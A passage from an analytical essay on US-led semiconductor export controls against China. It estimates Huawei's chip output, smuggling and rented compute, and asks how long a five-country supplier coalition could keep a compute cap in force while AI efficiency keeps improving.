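Suppose a quarter of the chips that the target already owns wear out each year while efficiency improves sixfold. After one year, the remaining chips could still achieve 4.5 times as much as the full stock could at the start, so a coalition that wants to prevent a fixed capability gains little by waiting for old chips to fail. Waiting helps more if the coalition wants a lead, because if world capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, a country that held 10 percent of the total and could add nothing would fall to about 4 percent.

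China can also make its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Their nominal computing power equals that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will ship. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. About a third of these Huawei chips rely on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

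Less than 4 percent is almost total denial if the aim is to preserve a lead, but it is still enough compute to break a fixed limit on training. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, 100,000 H100s need about four months for a training run a thousand times larger than their proposed ban allows. Huawei's output for 2026 would need about two weeks if one developer could use all of it. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, already holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and could do the same run in about five months. Huawei's chips do worse in practice than on paper, but even if they were half as good, the data center would need about ten months.

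Renting, which the rule of November 2026 restricts, is harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and that its author knew of none that shared the figure with the US government. Estimates of China's compute that count only chips inside the country are therefore too low by an unknown amount.

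Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute there, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate from court cases and press reports about chips leaving legitimate channels with another from evidence about sellers inside China. It depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which the researchers could only guess. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI modeled part of its method on the CNAS estimate.

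Even so, the smuggled chips shortened China's lag less than one might expect from their number. Without them, a gap of seven to one would have been about ten and a half to one. At a growth rate of 6 times a year, China would have been ten months behind instead of nine.

### How much of the gap the controls explain

Estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5 to 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information on about 500 large systems and gave China 15 percent of their performance and the United States 75 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* calculated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The two figures measure different things, since the first is based on where known supercomputers are and the second on who owns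 the chips.

A falling share could mean that the controls worked or that American companies spent more. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in an open market, although a shortage of compute also limits what they can earn. Some of the shortfall since 2025 has been Beijing's choice, because it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, after Washington had allowed sales again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, domestic suppliers are under pressure to cover up to 80 percent of Chinese demand.

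The evidence is better for Huawei's output, because the effects of the restrictions show in the design of its chips. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. For the next chip, Huawei had to rely much more on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. The new processors are smaller, probably because a less mature production process spoils too many large ones. The version that went into production first seems to use ordinary memory, with half the bandwidth. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also identified memory as the real choke point. On the Consortium's scale, changes of strategy like Huawei's would justify a 4 or 5 for the constraint outcome.

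Export controls explain only some of Huawei's weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which would make developers prefer Nvidia even without the controls.

The effect on Chinese AI models is the hardest to establish. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, appeared to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months and with less training compute. At the beginning of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That is close to the nine months implied by a seven-to-one gap in national compute and growth of 6 times a year, but the agreement may be luck, since no company trains with its whole country's chips. Chinese developers would also have trailed somewhat without the controls, so testing whether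 the controls constrained them requires a forecast of that lag. Because the observed lag is only a few months, there is little room for a large effect.

The controls may also have sped up the progress that undermines them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and more efficient methods, many of which they published. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't show that scarcity was the cause. Even if it was, the damage to a cap would be modest. If scarcity raised the yearly gain from 6 times to 8, a tenfold shortfall would last 13 months instead of 15. Published methods also help the leader, so they leave the ratio of compute unchanged.

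### The coalition that controls the supply

The coalition needs the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Japan supplies materials and, like the United States, essential chipmaking machines. These five can act without the Security Council, and the other four depend on the United States for their security. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, and notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

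The group still took time to assemble. The United States imposed its controls in October 2022, but Japan's comparable restrictions on equipment took effect only in July 2023, and the Netherlands' in September. Chinese chipmakers bought machines in the meantime, and kept buying through the gaps that remained. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

Chipmaking needs every part of the supply chain, so a departing member that supplies only one part can't restore the target's access alone. If the Netherlands sold China its best lithography machines tomorrow, Chinese factories would need years to use them well and would still be short of memory. South Korea could do more harm now, because memory limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects this to change by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows and the weaker performance of Huawei's processors becomes the bigger problem.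 Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories will then matter more, so the member that could do the most damage by leaving the coalition changes over time.

The United States can undo the denial fastest, because Nvidia sells the finished product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than Chinese chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. After Washington relaxed its rules that January, sales were limited mostly by Beijing's reluctance to buy, which a coalition can't count on.

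Companies in every member state have commercial interests that work against the coalition. A supplier that loses sales to the controls has little reason to look hard for leaks. Wccftech reports that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was still building chips from its stock of Samsung memory in 2026, more than a year after the US restricted such sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Quartz reports that the US official in charge of export controls contradicted him.

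In an invented example where each of the five members has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all five remain is 77 percent after one year, 60 percent after two and 28 percent after five. Real departures would be less independent, since one tends to encourage the next. On these odds, a coalition could probably hold for the year or two that a fixed cap lasts, but it would be unwise to rely on it for a decade.

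### What the denial has to outlast

If the coalition denies compute to preserve a lead, the denial has to outlast the target's efforts to build its own chip industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and finds that even large-scale memory smuggling wouldn't close the gap in total output. The coalition could therefore preserve its lead for the rest of the decade if it stayed together, but it would have to keep renewing the denial for as long as it wanted the lead.

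To prevent a fixed capability, the denial must last until the capability stops being dangerous or the target agrees not to pursue it. That could mean waiting for defenses against engineered diseases, or for methods of making highly capable AI safe. If such work takes five years and the cap lasts fifteen months, the denial fails even if nobody leaves the coalition. A single breach could end it sooner. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte. Once anyone publishes a dangerous model or loses control of a copy, withholding chips for training no longer helps.

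The coalition can make the cap last longer by tightening it. To offset efficiency gains, it has to divide the limit each year by a, the annual gain, which soon brings very small installations under control. If efficiency triples every year, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would have to fall below two chips after two years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the limit would fall below a single chip after about 19 months. By then inspectors would be looking for individual machines in offices and universities, and the small coalition of suppliers would no longer be enough, because those chips would have left the factory long before.

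Slowing the research works better. If limits on publishing and developing new methods cut the yearly efficiency gain from 6 times to 1.5 times, those gains would take 5.7 years to offset a tenfold shortfall in compute, instead of 1.3. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Such limits are more feasible because only a fairly small number of researchers can advance the frontier. But the limits must also bind researchers in the target state, which an embargo can't achieve without that state's cooperation. Limits on human researchers will be much less effective if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

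A stated end condition can shorten the time for which the coalition needs a cap, but it can't make the cap last longer, because it doesn't slow efficiency gains. If the target can end the denial by accepting inspections and the same limits as everyone else, the denial only has to last until the target decides that this is the better deal. The agreement then restrains the target instead. If efficiency improves 6 to 20 times a year, a coalition holding the target to a tenth of the compute it needs has nine to fifteen months to bring it to that decision. The condition also gives suppliers a date or an event to wait for, which makes lost sales easier to bear. But all five governments would have to lift the controls when the target met the condition, including those whose companies had benefited from the lead.
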